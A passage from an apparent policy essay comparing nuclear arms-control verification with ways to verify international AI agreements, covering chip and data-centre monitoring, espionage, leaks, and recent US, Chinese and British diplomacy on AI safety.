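| Countries declare their nuclear material and where it is | Countries declare their data centres and chips | The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, while a bomb's need for material changes little |
| Managed access | Inspectors check chips and power meters, but not code | Permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips |
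| A sensor that shows only whether a missile is banned | A test that releases only a pass or a fail | A missile's size is fixed, but developers can change their software to pass |
| About 300 remote stations listen for nuclear tests | Satellites watch data centres | From above, training looks much like any other heavy use |

The record of nuclear verification is encouraging. According to Baker, the strongest system for each of the three main kinds of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, and these systems caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Some violations may have gone undetected. Earlier, weaker systems did fail: international inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors much more power. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted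 missile inspections in stages, first for intermediate-range missiles and later for long-range ones.

States have also made useful agreements that left some sites unmonitored. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack, and that Iran might have rejected any deal that included it. An AI agreement could similarly cover commercial data centres and exclude military ones, but only if the excluded sites were too small to train a frontier model. Otherwise a government could move its training there.

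Baker's comparison is weakest where it depends on physical scarcity. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and making them is the hardest part of building a bomb. Chips are also hard to make, but a better algorithm can replace many of them and fits in a short document. Cold War rivals also accepted some agreements partly because each could destroy the other anyway. If one country expects to win an AI race outright, it no longer has that reason for restraint, and monitoring technology can't provide one.

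Baker and Daley disagree less than it seems. Baker argues that preparation could reduce the trade-off to a level states have accepted before, and Daley argues that AI could increase it again. Neither has tested a system against a hostile state. The optimists' case is strongest for narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cluster trained any model above a threshold. Daley's objections apply more to a continuous supply of detailed data.

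### Spies and leaks

Some agreements need no inspectors because each side can learn enough by spying. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of a new battleship "from one source or another". Limits on aircraft failed because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Checking compliance would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would reveal how small its stocks of war material had become.

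Satellites can find a large data centre, as they can a battleship. A training run is harder to identify because, as in an aircraft factory, the same equipment has peaceful uses. Espionage can therefore support an agreement on the number of chips much better than one on how they are used.

Spying on AI companies also does more harm than counting ships. Reporting that a battleship existed didn't help anyone build another, but a spy who gets into an AI company to find out whether it is training a model may come back with the method or the weights. Governments therefore have good reason to improve security. As they do, each will know less about the other and depend more on what the other agrees to show.

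Leaks are useful but unpredictable. American intelligence learned about much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Governments may also be unable to use what they learn. A government that accuses its rival of a secret training run may have to reveal its source to convince anyone, and may lose the source as a result.

### Where diplomacy stands

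In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the letter asks for preparation, not a slowdown now. That made it easier to sign, but the letter doesn't specify what countries would have to show each other.

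The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to share a little information. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release. These steps are easy but provide little assurance, because each government chooses what to tell the other. In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would be very hard to verify, since a military could remove the human approval step by changing its software.

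Chinese officials have supported cooperation on AI but resisted calls to slow its development. China's ambassador to Washington said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", in an interview covered by *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for globally applicable rules and human control of AI. But in September the foreign ministry had dismissed American warnings about rapid development as disruptive. The research firm Omdia thinks Beijing sees the warnings as an attempt to secure a US advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. These statements don't show whether China would declare its data centres or admit foreign inspectors.

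American policy has given China some grounds for suspicion. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, including knowledge essential to AI supply chains, from "hostile actors" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The United States placed new limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips within a day, and China threatened to retaliate (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The United States can restrict chips and still exchange safety information without contradicting itself, but the restrictions make it harder to ask China where its chips are, because the answer would help the United States enforce them.

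Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and the leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until then to act.

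The compact proposes checks on companies, so it wouldn't by itself let the United States and China verify each other's claims. A trusted third party could help. Coe and Vaynman suggest a monitor that sees everything it needs and tells the other side only whether the host country is complying. Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. But China may not accept Britain in that role, because Britain signed the November declaration alongside the United States. After the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq, China would also want proof that no intelligence agency could read the monitor's files.

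American and Chinese scientists could begin testing the equipment before their governments settle these questions. Daley cites an international group of scientific experts that spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before governments adopted some of its methods in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI researchers would need to move far faster. They could start with a cluster that runs only openly published models, where there is little to steal, and measure how well the equipment detects hidden training and how much other information it reveals.
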